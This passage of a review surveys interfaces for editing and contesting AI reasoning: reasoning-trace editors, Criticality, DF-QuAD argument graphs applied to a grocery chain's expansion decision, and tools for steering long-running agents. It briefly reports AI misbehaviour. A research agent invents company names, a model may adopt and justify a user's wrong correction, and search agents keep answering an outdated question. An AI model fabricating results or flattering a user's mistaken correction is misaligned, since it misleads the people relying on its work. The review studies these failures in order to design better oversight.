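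It is also unclear how so few people covered so many problems. The GSM8K test set contains 1,319 questions. Participants averaged 285 seconds per task with Vis-CoT, so going through the set once would have taken them more than 100 hours combined.

Newer models have surpassed these results. Schröppel (2026) reports in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.3% on the same maths problems with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no human help. That is higher than Llama-2 scored with people correcting it. The gains from Vis-CoT are therefore weak evidence about whether a person would improve a current model's reasoning.

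In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets users edit an AI's reasoning trace as they would edit a document with tracked changes. They developed it because models corrected in chat often admit the mistake and then repeat it.

Zhou and colleagues found that if they returned only the edited text, it looked so much like the original that the model could repeat its earlier error. Their software therefore puts the user's changes in bold, deletes most of what follows them, and hides the numbers in the unedited text. A second model then condenses the result into a new prompt. When the researchers left out the text processing, the model's correction accuracy fell by about 23%.

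On 20,000 difficult science and maths problems, the model Qwen-VL-Max initially got 54% right. One round of correction raised this to 65% when the feedback came through chat and to 75% when it came through edits. An automated agent with access to the reference solutions wrote most of the corrections, so the experiment shows that editing is a good way to pass on a correction someone already has, but not that users can find the error themselves. Zhou and colleagues say that their method depends on users being able to do so. They also warn that the model may follow a user's wrong correction and justify it.

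Schröppel tested a tool in which people have to find the errors themselves. The model writes its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and an intermediate result. Users can click a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they correct a step, the model keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest.

The final sample was 80 people recruited online. Each checked Llama-3.3-70B's answers to four maths problems, two correct and two incorrect. Some saw the structured steps, and the others saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Both groups gave feedback on the answers they thought were wrong, and the model tried again.

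The group with structured steps rated the tool as significantly more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But they were no better at the task. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps recognised any of the wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. Among those who did, feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time with structured steps and 60% with ordinary reasoning. The differences in judging and correcting answers were not statistically significant, so the structured steps may not have done any harm.

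Schröppel suggests that length may be the cause, because the structured reasoning was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning. A self-contained step has to repeat facts from earlier steps, which makes it easier to check by itself but gives the user more to read.

These results make Hippo's ratings harder to rely on. Schröppel's participants gave higher ratings but were no better at catching wrong answers. Hippo's users also felt more in control and felt they understood the reasoning better, but their task had no wrong answers to catch. Hippo might still help people catch errors, since the tools and tasks were different and Schröppel's design has no equivalent of Hippo's flagged questions.

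### Keeping a record of the whole conversation

A strategy question usually takes more than one exchange. The head of strategy may discuss the border plan with an AI for six weeks, and an assumption from the first day may end up in dozens of later answers. Conklin and North designed the workspace they described in November 2026 for this situation.

The workspace stores each exchange on a "Knowledge Card". The card contains the prompt, the response, any reasoning text the provider makes available, and a graph of that reasoning. It also records the user's notes and changes, and where each piece of material came from. If the provider returns no reasoning, the card shows that none was available. Links between cards show where one exchange uses ideas from another.

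When a user revises something, the workspace is meant to start a new branch and leave the original conversation intact. The head of strategy could then compare the branch that uses the corrected supplier prices with the version the board saw last week. Before sending anything to the model, the workspace would show which material it was keeping, leaving out or replacing, and check whether the old prices still appeared in a summary.

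Most of the interface is still at the planning stage. The prototype displays prompts, responses and reasoning side by side, with graphs and navigation tools, but a user's edits don't yet change what the model does next. A proposed feature would direct users to uncertain steps with large consequences, but it hasn't been tested.

Some obstacles are outside the designers' control because AI companies handle old reasoning differently. Users can't edit the reasoning that OpenAI hides, and DeepSeek's interface ignores reasoning from earlier turns unless the request also gives the model tools to use. A user could therefore correct earlier reasoning without affecting later answers. In such cases, Conklin and North would state the correction directly in a new request.

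Their evaluation is under way, but they have published no results and have not yet set a sample size. In one part, participants will have to revise an early assumption that later answers have reused. The researchers will measure whether people find all the affected conclusions and whether the old assumption comes back. This would be a more realistic test for strategy work than a single maths problem.

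*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a record across several exchanges, but of the user's reasoning. As someone plans with the AI, the tool picks out their beliefs, preferences, constraints and facts, and draws the connections between them. For example, a traveller may say that they usually choose cheap hotels but would pay more for verified reviews. CogInstrument tries to show that one preference depends on the other, rather than listing them separately. Similarly, the grocery chain's owners might want their money back within five years, but accept seven for a site they could easily resell.

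CogInstrument keeps the AI's suggestions in a separate layer, and they become part of the user's own reasoning only if the user confirms them. Without this separation, a growth target that the model proposed in the second week could look like the owners' own policy by the fifth.

Wang and colleagues compared CogInstrument with an ordinary chat window in a study of 12 experienced users. Both tools used GPT-5.3. Participants planned trips, a fitness programme or a course of study, and the researchers added three conflicting constraints halfway through each task. Across 17 questions, ratings averaged 5.80 out of 7 for CogInstrument and 3.34 for the chat window. Participants said that CogInstrument made it easier to revise their reasoning and that they felt more in control. They also reported more mental effort and did not find it more usable overall.

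Wang and colleagues wrote the questionnaire for this study. It asked about things that CogInstrument displays and a chat window doesn't, such as how ideas depend on one another, so a large difference is unsurprising. They did not measure the quality of the plans or how accurately the tool captured people's reasoning.

### One correction in three tools

The table compares Hippo, Vis-CoT and the Conklin and North workspace.

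| | What the user sees | When the user can act | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo (Pang and colleagues) | One trace as a tree of topics, with links to the answer | While the tree is growing, at flagged questions, and after the answer | The reasoning text from which the model writes its answer; other nodes stay the same |
| Vis-CoT (Pather and colleagues) | One trace as a graph of steps, with confidence scores | After the model has finished its reasoning | Pruning removes a step and all later ones; the model continues from any step the user adds |
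| Workspace (Conklin and North) | A whole conversation as linked cards | At any earlier point in the conversation | In the proposed version, the context for a new branch; the original stays the same |

Suppose the head of strategy learns from the loyalty-card records that half of the expected foreign sales would replace sales at the chain's own border stores. In Hippo, they could add this to the demand node, but would then have to look for every other node that used the old sales figure. In Vis-CoT, they could prune the demand step and graft on the correct one, and the model would recalculate everything after it, but they would then need to check that the model had not dropped anything useful. The full version of the workspace would identify later answers that relied on the old figure, including those from previous weeks, although it might miss some.

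In all three, the user has to know about the problem first. The loyalty-card records are in the chain's own database, but rearranging the trace won't bring them up if neither the model nor the head of strategy looks for them.

The effect of an edit is also hard to judge. If the AI recommended ten sites before the correction and two afterwards, the correction may be the reason, but a model can give different answers to the same question. In their evaluation, Conklin and North plan to generate several continuations for each edit. The head of strategy could similarly run the original and corrected versions five times each. If the original version also recommends two sites in some runs, the edit mattered less than it seemed.

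## How can reasoning be laid out so that each claim can be contested?

Hippo and Vis-CoT start from the reasoning the model generates, so an assumption missing from that text has no node for the user to edit. Other tools have the model fill in a form with separate fields for things such as assumptions and opposing views. A thin entry is then easier to notice, and the user can object to it without rewriting the rest. Some tools borrow the form from critical thinking courses. Others turn the reasoning into a graph of claims for and against a conclusion, and calculate how much each objection should weaken that conclusion.

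### What five professionals wanted

Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, describe a tool for decisions that rest on a long document, such as a market report. Before building it, they interviewed five people who make or recommend business decisions in banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance. Three struggled to convey their goals to a model. One said, "Solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem." The same person had seen a model give a range of 34–42% and couldn't tell whether it had made up the numbers.

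The interviewers also showed the five participants sketches of an interface with different styles of guidance. Four preferred direct recommendations about what to change, and one preferred Socratic questions. Nobody wanted provocations, which participants found "confrontational" and "unhelpfully vague". One participant liked a concrete next step because it saved time.

The interviewees were reacting to sketches in a short session, so we learn what they like, which may differ from what helps them decide. *It makes you think* (2025) reports that provocations help restore critical thinking to knowledge work done with AI. There was a similar gap in experiments on organised opposition, where groups that argued made better decisions in many cases but were less willing to accept them. A tool that follows the interviewees' preferences will probably be more pleasant to use, but it will also leave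 users less to work out for themselves.

### How Criticality builds an argument

Chang and colleagues took their headings from the Paul-Elder framework, a method for teaching critical thinking. It divides reasoning into "elements of thought", such as purpose, assumptions and implications, and judges them by nine standards, including clarity, accuracy and fairness. Suppose the grocery chain's head of strategy uploads a 200-page report on food retail in the neighbouring country and asks whether to enter. Criticality would work through the question in this order:

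1. It writes down its understanding of the purpose and the key questions. The head of strategy can correct these before the tool goes any further, for example by adding the owners' five-year payback limit.
2. It lists assumptions, perspectives and important concepts. The head of strategy can edit items or switch them on and off.
3. It compares the options in a matrix, with a score for each option on each criterion. The head of strategy gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10.
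4. It draws conclusions from the matrix and sets out their short-, medium- and long-term implications.
5. It writes a summary for the board, with links back to the reasoning and the report.

Each part of the reasoning builds on the one before, so an early correction saves work later. In an example from Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT 5 Pro reasoned for about five minutes before the user could respond. Asking users to approve each part is also a mild form of cognitive forcing, a design feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer.

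Criticality searches the uploaded report for passages that bear on each claim and sorts them into five levels, from strong support to strong contradiction. Clicking on a passage opens the report at that point. The tool also grades each part against the nine standards and shows the grades as red, yellow or green icons. When an icon is red, the user can press "auto-fix", review the suggested wording and accept it. The tool then grades the part again. A user could therefore turn every icon green without adding any facts. A clear, precise and well-organised assumption can meet the tool's standards and still be false.

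The matrix is the part where value judgments are easiest to contest. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, leasing ten sites scores 4 for payback and 9 for growth, while refurbishing the existing stores scores 8 and 3. With weights of 8 for payback and 5 for growth, refurbishment wins by 79 to 77. If the chief executive raises the weight on growth to 6, leasing wins by 86 to 82. The board can now see that the choice depends on a small disagreement about the weight on growth, which it could not have learned from a polished recommendation.

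The scores are harder to interpret because criticality combines the user's preferences, the grades for critical thinking and the balance of evidence in the report. An option can score badly because it is a poor choice, because the model described it poorly, or because the report contradicts something said about it. The user should open a cell to see these components before concluding that, say, a franchise would be slow to pay back.

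### Assumptions that start switched off

Criticality switches off and fades any item that the report contradicts or contains too little to support, and it moves the best-supported items to the top. The user can switch items back on, and the tool generates the next part using only those that are on. Chang and colleagues say this protects the integrity of the reasoning by passing on only what the evidence supports.

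This protects a hurried user from claims the model made up. But a report on the neighbouring country probably contains nothing about the grocery chain's own border stores. Suppose the model lists the assumption that half of the new stores' sales will be taken from those stores. Criticality would find little support for it in the report and switch it off, even though it may matter more than anything else on the list. The claim that cross-border shopping shows strong demand might have six supporting passages and stay at the top of the list.

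The tool treats missing evidence and contrary evidence the same way, but they call for different responses. If the report doesn't cover the border stores, someone should check the loyalty-card records. If it contradicts a claim, someone should ask whether the plan would still work without that claim.

Switching off an assumption also doesn't stop a plan from depending on it. Suppose the report predicts a sharp rise in wholesale prices, which contradicts the assumption that suppliers will deliver at today's prices. Criticality would fade that assumption and leave it out of the later parts. But the ten sites may still be profitable only at today's prices, and the board would no longer see a warning about that. A team using dialectical inquiry would instead draw up a plan for the higher prices.

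The default also makes users decide whether to overrule the tool, rather than whether they believe an assumption, and many people will need a stronger reason to overrule it. Chang and colleagues imagine a student, Marcus, who uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to help him choose a career. He notices that an assumption about how quickly he can learn technical skills has been switched off, reads the passage that weakly contradicts it, decides that his own situation matters more, and switches it back on. This is how the feature should work, but it depends on Marcus being curious enough to look into an assumption that the interface has faded.

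People in a hurry may never read that line. Thieyre (2024) points out that, when time is short, how people read a debate determines which arguments they see, and so how strong they judge them to be. A safer design might label items "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered by this report", and leave them all on until the user decides. Researchers could compare the two designs by planting one true assumption that the report doesn't mention and one false assumption that it supports, then counting how often users keep each one.

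### Thirteen people compare Criticality with ChatGPT

Chang and colleagues tested Criticality with 13 people, who each made two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Participants could steer and repair the reasoning as Criticality produced it, and they often preferred Criticality to ChatGPT. Raters who did not know which tool a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better.

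Blind rating makes this stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey. However, the raters judged the written case for a decision, and participants using Criticality could draw on its summary, with trade-offs, alternatives and links to evidence. That would very likely improve the rationale. But a board paper recommending ten sites could cite the market report throughout and still be wrong because it counts the border shoppers twice. The study also compared the whole tool with ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the switched-off assumptions helped or harmed.

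Evidence links may also make people feel better prepared to defend whatever they have concluded. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) describes a data-analysis tool that links users' insights to their sources. Participants who used it gave significantly higher ratings for revisiting their reasoning, exploring alternatives and defending their conclusions. One felt more confident because the evidence came "from different places, not just one metric". Using several sources is a good reason for more confidence if they are independent and relevant, which users still have to check.

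### Claims that support and attack each other

Criticality shows which passages contradict a claim, but an objection affects the recommendation only through whatever the model writes next. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, makes this effect explicit by representing reasoning as a graph. Each node is a claim, and each link shows that one claim supports or attacks another. Many recent tools use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, a graph with both kinds of link ("bipolar") and a strength from 0 to 1 for each claim ("quantitative").

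Each claim starts with a base score, which is how strong it seems before anyone considers the arguments that support or attack it. A fixed rule then adjusts the score according to those arguments. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) presents one widely used rule, DF-QuAD, designed for "wicked" problems, in which knowledge is incomplete or conflicting, stakeholders disagree, and each decision affects others. Most strategic decisions fit that description.

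The example is a real engineering question about whether a central system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Two arguments support central control: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. But there are three objections to the argument about elderly occupants, including that the building is meant for young professionals. If every claim starts with a score of 0.5, those objections reduce that argument's score to about 0.06. Central control still ends up at 0.77, compared with 0.5 for occupant control, and almost all of its advantage comes from saving energy.

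An older rule, QuAD, gives the same result here, but the strengths it assigns can jump suddenly. Rago and colleagues explain that under QuAD, a claim with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, then rise abruptly when someone added one very weak supporter. DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free QuAD") removes these jumps.

### The border plan as a calculation

Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate the formulas from the 2016 paper. DF-QuAD first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number and all its attackers into another. For two arguments with strengths v₁ and v₂, the combined strength is:

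v₁ + v₂ − (v₁ × v₂)

The rule combines each further argument with the result so far in the same way. The total never exceeds 1. A side with no arguments counts as 0.

The rule then adjusts the claim's base score, b, using the combined support, s, and the combined attack, a:

- If support is stronger than attack, the new strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − a).
- Otherwise, the new strength is b − b × (a − s).

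For example, the claim "The chain should enter the market" has a neutral base score of 0.5. Its one supporter, "Foreign shoppers already drive to our border stores", scores 0.8, and its one attacker, "Rents near the border are high", scores 0.6. Support is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The head of strategy then checks the loyalty-card records and adds another attacker at 0.5: "Many of the new sales would replace sales at our border stores." The two attackers combine to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Support and attack are now equal, so the claim falls to 0.5.

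The table shows this change and two others that the head of strategy could have made to the same starting graph.

| Change to the graph | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of "enter the market" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Add the loyalty-card objection (0.5) as an attack on the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Add the same objection as an attack on the supporter | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
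| Add a reworded copy of the rent objection (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

The loyalty-card objection is a reply to the argument about foreign shoppers, so the head of strategy could attach it there instead. It would then cut that argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.4, and the claim would fall to 0.4. The same objection with the same score lowers the claim's score twice as much in one place as in the other. Repeating the rent objection in different words also weakens the claim, even though it adds no new information. Before trusting the number, someone has to check where each argument is attached and whether any overlap.

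### What the calculation guarantees

DF-QuAD guarantees that an objection has a traceable effect. The head of strategy can show the board that the loyalty-card objection lowered the claim from 0.6 to 0.5 and that nothing else changed. Rerunning the calculation gives the same answer, whereas a chatbot might write a different recommendation each time.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the starting scores are right. If the argument about foreign shoppers should have scored 0.6 instead of 0.8, the claim would have started at 0.5 and the new objection would have lowered it to 0.4. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a different scoring formula, likewise says that its checks establish that the numbers are stable in one example, but not that the decision is valid or the scores are well calibrated.

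Quadratic energy is a reasonable alternative to DF-QuAD. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the formulas for both. Quadratic energy adds up the supporters, subtracts the attackers, and gives small differences little weight. It scores the border plan's claim at about 0.52 before the loyalty-card objection and 0.46 after it. The plan therefore goes from almost neutral to slightly unattractive, whereas under DF-QuAD it goes from fairly promising to neutral. A board that treats 0.5 as the dividing line could reach different decisions with the two rules, so it should choose the rule before it sees the result.

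Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, try to improve the scores by training a model to assign them. Their system generates arguments for and against a factual claim, scores them, and uses DF-QuAD to calculate the claim's strength. It then labels the claim true, false or, if the strength falls between two thresholds, as 0.5 normally would, uncertain. On two sets of claims, the trained system did better than earlier argument-based methods and was competitive with models that predict the answer directly. But the training relied on claims that people had already labelled, and nobody has a comparable set of market-entry decisions.

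Freedman and colleagues describe their system's verdicts as faithful by construction, because the system calculates each one from the arguments and scores it displays. This is an advantage over an ordinary reasoning trace, which may have little to do with the answer. But a language model still produces the arguments and scores, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

The graph may also be wrong. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), a position paper, assumes a correct graph but acknowledges that extracting arguments reliably remains a major bottleneck. It also warns that users may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident. In the border example, a store manager who wants the refurbishment money could add five weak objections at 0.2 each, and DF-QuAD would lower the claim from 0.6 to 0.47. The paper suggests limiting who can contribute and giving more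 weight to trusted sources, but both would be difficult in a company where the chief executive controls the permissions.

A single score can also hide a disagreement about goals. Suppose the only attacker is "The stores will take more than five years to pay back". The owners might give it 0.9 and the chief executive 0.3, so entering the market would score 0.45 for the owners and 0.75 for the chief executive. Averaging the scores would give a number that neither side believes. Keeping a separate copy of the graph for each side would be better, because it would show that both sides agree about the shoppers but disagree about how long they are willing to wait.

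Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues studied how argument graphs relate to decision matrices and concluded that it is pointless to look for a universally best method. They recommend comparing the methods' assumptions as well as their results, with help from people who know the decision. For the grocery chain, a matrix is probably better for comparing four options on several criteria, and a graph for examining why an option scored well.

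### Two tools that calculate with arguments

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool that applies this approach to yes-or-no questions, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. A language model generates supporting and attacking arguments, and its stated confidence in each becomes that argument's base score. Users can change a score with a slider, add arguments, or upload a PDF for the model to draw on. The tool then recalculates the answer using DF-QuAD or one of two other rules.

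ArgLLM-App initially generates a graph with at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users. The border plan would probably need more. Someone could attack the claim by pointing to high rents, and someone else could reply that the chain can negotiate. The objection that the landlord has three other bidders would then need a third layer. Users can add such arguments by hand.

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) answers open-ended questions in an ordinary chat and pairs each answer with an argument map in one of four formats, including the graphs of support and attack described above. Other language models vote on whether the map is good enough, and the original model repairs maps that fail.

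In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review a paper. In the first draft of the map, the two supporting arguments weren't linked to the claim that the researcher should accept, so only the arguments against it would have counted. Two of the three judges rejected this draft. The repaired map scored the claim at 40%. The researcher thought the model had underestimated how much time they had, and raised the score of the argument about their time from 0.60 to 0.90, which raised the claim's score to 52%.

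When the researcher submitted this edit with a note, the model accepted it, dropped an objection about other commitments and produced a new map at 63%. Nowak and colleagues attribute the whole 23-point rise to correcting one assumption. The calculation accounts for the first 12 points, but the other 11 came after the model had read the note and redrawn the map. Dropping the objection may have been sensible, since the note dealt with it, but the user can no longer explain the result by arithmetic alone.

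After a user edits the map, Glassbox prompts the model to either adopt the change or justify keeping its original version. Because the AI can disagree with the user, Glassbox is closer to a dialectical interface than a tool that accepts every new score is.

Writing reasoning as a map might also make a model's answers worse. Nowak and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 on three sets of questions, with the judges turned off. Accuracy mostly stayed close to what the models achieved with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The largest drops were on StrategyQA, where DeepSeek scored 84.6% with ordinary reasoning and 79.5% with a graph of support and attack. For a strategy team, a small loss of accuracy might be worthwhile if the map helped people find more errors than it introduced.

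### Who does what in the argument?

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general design, in which a language model generates the arguments and separate software evaluates them with a fixed rule. Every argument points to the text it came from, so people can check whether the model invented it. When a person changes an argument, the software updates everything that depends on it.

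They give a medical example in which the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. A doctor adds that this patient has a contraindication, a reason not to take the drug. The software carries the objection through the graph, and the recommendation may change to an alternative. The doctor needs to supply only the missing fact. In the grocery chain, the finance director could likewise add a rent quote without rewriting the rest of the plan.

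Vasileiou and colleagues want people to set the goals and values while the AI connects claims to evidence. They say any test of such a system should measure whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than working alone, whether people and AI together make fewer errors than either would separately, and how easily people can find mistakes. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't measure any of these.

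Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, use the same elements of thought as Criticality, but ask the person to state their own as well. They suggest that the roles of person and AI should change as the work progresses, and describe four pairs:

- Explorer and Guide: the head of strategy is still looking for options, and the AI suggests directions and explains why it chose them.
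- Investigator and Informant: the head of strategy asks about rents or customs rules, and the AI provides evidence and shows how it reached its conclusions.
- Teacher and Student: the head of strategy explains how the chain's suppliers work, and the AI shows what it has changed as a result. They can also swap roles.
- Judge and Advocate: the board evaluates the plan, and the AI presents the evidence, trade-offs and alternatives.

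Dasgupta and colleagues also propose replacing the thumbs-down button with feedback on a particular element. The head of strategy could mark an assumption as wrong, a source as unreliable or a consequence as missing. This would identify what the model should fix, and a record of the objections would show whether people kept correcting the same kind of mistake. *Rationalize* is a conceptual framework whose matrix of roles and elements lists things to design and measure.

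*Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that could work in an existing chat window, called the Architect's Pen after the way architects think by drawing. A person sketches an idea, the model puts it into words, and the person reflects on the result, with deliberate stages for trying to prove the idea wrong and revising it. For the border plan, the head of strategy might write two sentences about why shoppers would come, have the model develop them into an argument, then look for a fact that would disprove it.

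Rosenbacke and colleagues believe that language models only simulate reasoning, so the person must supply the real reflection. That belief is hard to reconcile with the progress in mathematics and science that Bengio and colleagues report, but the procedure doesn't depend on it, because even a very capable model may lack the loyalty-card records. The procedure leaves a trail that an auditor could follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues set out hypotheses and a study design for testing whether the procedure helps.

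### Tests with users

Few people have tried these systems in experiments that could show whether contesting an argument improves a decision. Dejl and colleagues report no user study of ArgLLM-App. Nowak and colleagues plan to study whether Glassbox's maps help people detect planted errors, and to compare the judges' votes with human ratings.

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) describes a larger study of arguing with an AI. An AI assistant made a case about whether a fictional venue suited a company team-building event. Over up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three supplied counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. The researchers analysed data from 184 people to see how well an AI could model what each person believed. A good model might help an AI direct its objections at the belief that matters most. However, participants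 did not have to think of their own counterarguments.

*Critical Inker* (2026) presents a prototype that analyses the arguments in the user's writing and either displays their structure or generates Socratic questions about weak connections. The structures it extracted overlapped by 91.2% with those identified by human annotators, and it was 87% accurate at classifying arguments as valid or invalid. In early feedback, users found the display clear but "complex". The questions prompted some reflection but occasionally annoyed people who thought they had already answered them.

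A system can also contest the user's argument for a decision. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people predicted house prices, and an AI model analysed how changes to their reasoning would affect the prediction, to help them find and correct flaws. They relied less on wrong AI advice than people with conventional AI support, but the method took more mental effort. It seemed particularly helpful for some groups, such as people already very familiar with AI.

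## How can a person steer AI work that runs for hours?

A person can go through the reasoning in Criticality and the argument graphs in one sitting. But AI agents now work for hours or days, often in large teams, and produce far more. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

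Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. If we roughly assume that a token is three-quarters of a word, the agents produced 97.5 billion words. Reading them all would take one person about 6.8 million hours, or 3,400 years at 2,000 hours a year.

Smaller runs have the same problem. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes 16 agents that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They generated 140 million tokens, much of it code, which would take about 7,350 hours to read at the same speed. Even if the grocery chain's agents produced only 5 million tokens on the border plan, the head of strategy would need about 260 hours to read them, or more than six working weeks.

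OpenAI's researchers still steered their agents. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after some had solved a related problem. They relied on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to report what the agents had found and to share each group's most useful insights with the others.

### Agreeing on a plan first

In co-planning, a person and an agent agree on the steps before the agent starts work. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, present a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and edit files. It works like this:

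1. The user describes a task. If the request is unclear, Magentic-UI asks a question.
2. Magentic-UI writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
3. The user edits the steps, or asks for changes in the chat, and then accepts the plan.
4. The agents carry out the plan. The user can pause them at any time, change later steps or take over the browser.
5. Magentic-UI asks for approval before actions that may be harmful or hard to undo, such as uploading a file.
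6. It gives an answer, and the user can look back through the steps or ask follow-up questions.

For the border plan, the agent might propose to collect data on rents, estimate demand and compare leasing with a franchise. The head of strategy could add "find out where our foreign shoppers live" before the demand estimate. Adding that step takes a minute and could keep the agents from working for hours on a plan that counts the same shoppers twice.

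Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Using GPT-4o and no user, it answered 30.3% correctly. When a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had notes on how to solve each task, accuracy rose to 51.9%, although Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents had failed to give one, so some of the improvement may have come from the simulated user doing the work itself.

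Users can make an AI's plans worse. In an experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a GPT-3.5 assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could step in while it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The original plans were correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

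When people edited the assistant's plans, they lowered the average quality of each of the three correct plans and improved only one of the flawed ones. In a task about setting alarms, the assistant got the right result 95% of the time when people left everything to it, compared with 75% when they could edit the plan but not step in later. People were also poor at spotting bad plans. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan. Across all six tasks, involving people did not consistently improve accuracy, and it increased their mental load.

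A current model would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5, so users would have fewer errors to fix and would be more likely to make a good step worse by editing it. But the participants had no knowledge to add, because the task descriptions contained everything they needed. The head of strategy knows about the border stores and can get the loyalty-card records, so the case for co-planning is stronger in strategy work than this experiment suggests.

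### Stopping at checkpoints

A plan can't cover everything the agents will find, so some tools add checkpoints, where the person looks at an intermediate result before the work continues. This helped in one task in *Plan-Then-Execute*. The assistant had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the right result about 5% of the time working alone, and 23% when people could step in.

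*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for scientists that puts an AI agent's plan inside a document. The user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run the steps one at a time, correct a result and rerun a step. If the agent's list of papers is missing an important one, the user can add it before the agent writes a summary.

In a study, 16 researchers gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for ease of steering, compared with 3 for a chat interface. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa. They spent about a third of the session just inspecting output when using Cocoa, compared with more than half when using the chat interface. But they rated the two tools as equally useful, and the study doesn't show that Cocoa led to better research.

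Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the lab, participants had given most steps to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, including high-level strategic decisions. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation. Nobody had done it before, the participant said, "so I don't trust the agent".

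Checkpoints are especially relevant to deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. Yang and Weng (2025) complain that most of these agents run in a "fire-and-forget" mode. Their system, *ResearStudio*, lets a user pause the run, edit the plan or code, and resume.

*InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by drawing the agent's searches as a graph, so users can trace a claim back to its source. In the paper's example, a recruiter wants a list of founders from a start-up programme. She notices that the agent keeps getting "file not found" errors, checks the programme's own list and discovers that the agent has made up company names. She stops it and tells it to work through the real list. If she had waited for the final report, she would not have seen the errors that made her suspicious.

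Fifteen frequent users of research agents tried the system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rated it 4.80 out of 5 for making the process transparent and 4.40 for letting them steer. The study had no comparison group, and Pan and colleagues did not check whether steering made the reports more accurate. One participant was "quite confident" that the report was truthful because they had gradually come to trust the agent while working with it. That is a weak reason for confidence unless the participant also checked the claims.

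The agent may also fail to follow a new instruction. *SteerSearch* (2026) reports that search models trained on single questions can stick to the original question after a user changes it. In one example, a model found relevant evidence after the change but still answered the old question. *SteerSearch* trains models on searches in which the question changes at unpredictable points. Without such training, an agent that began with "Should we lease ten sites?" might keep answering that question after the head of strategy asks about a franchise.

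### Asking only what could change the decision

Hippo's designers found that stopping at every step would exhaust the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the user's effort in replying. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be now, and how good it would be on average once it had the answer. The difference is the value of the question.

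Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that most sales at the ten new stores would be additional, earning the chain €10 million, and a 40% chance that most would come from the border stores, losing it €12 million. If the chain stays out, it gains and loses nothing.

- If the agent must choose now, leasing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = €1.2 million on average, so it recommends leasing.
- If the loyalty-card records could settle the matter, the chain would lease only when the sales were additional. That is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = €6 million on average.

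Asking for the records is therefore worth €4.8 million, far more than the cost of an analyst's afternoon. The agent may be even less sure whether the board wants its figures in euros or the neighbouring country's currency, but the answer wouldn't change the decision, so the agent can pick one without asking. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below some threshold would miss this difference.

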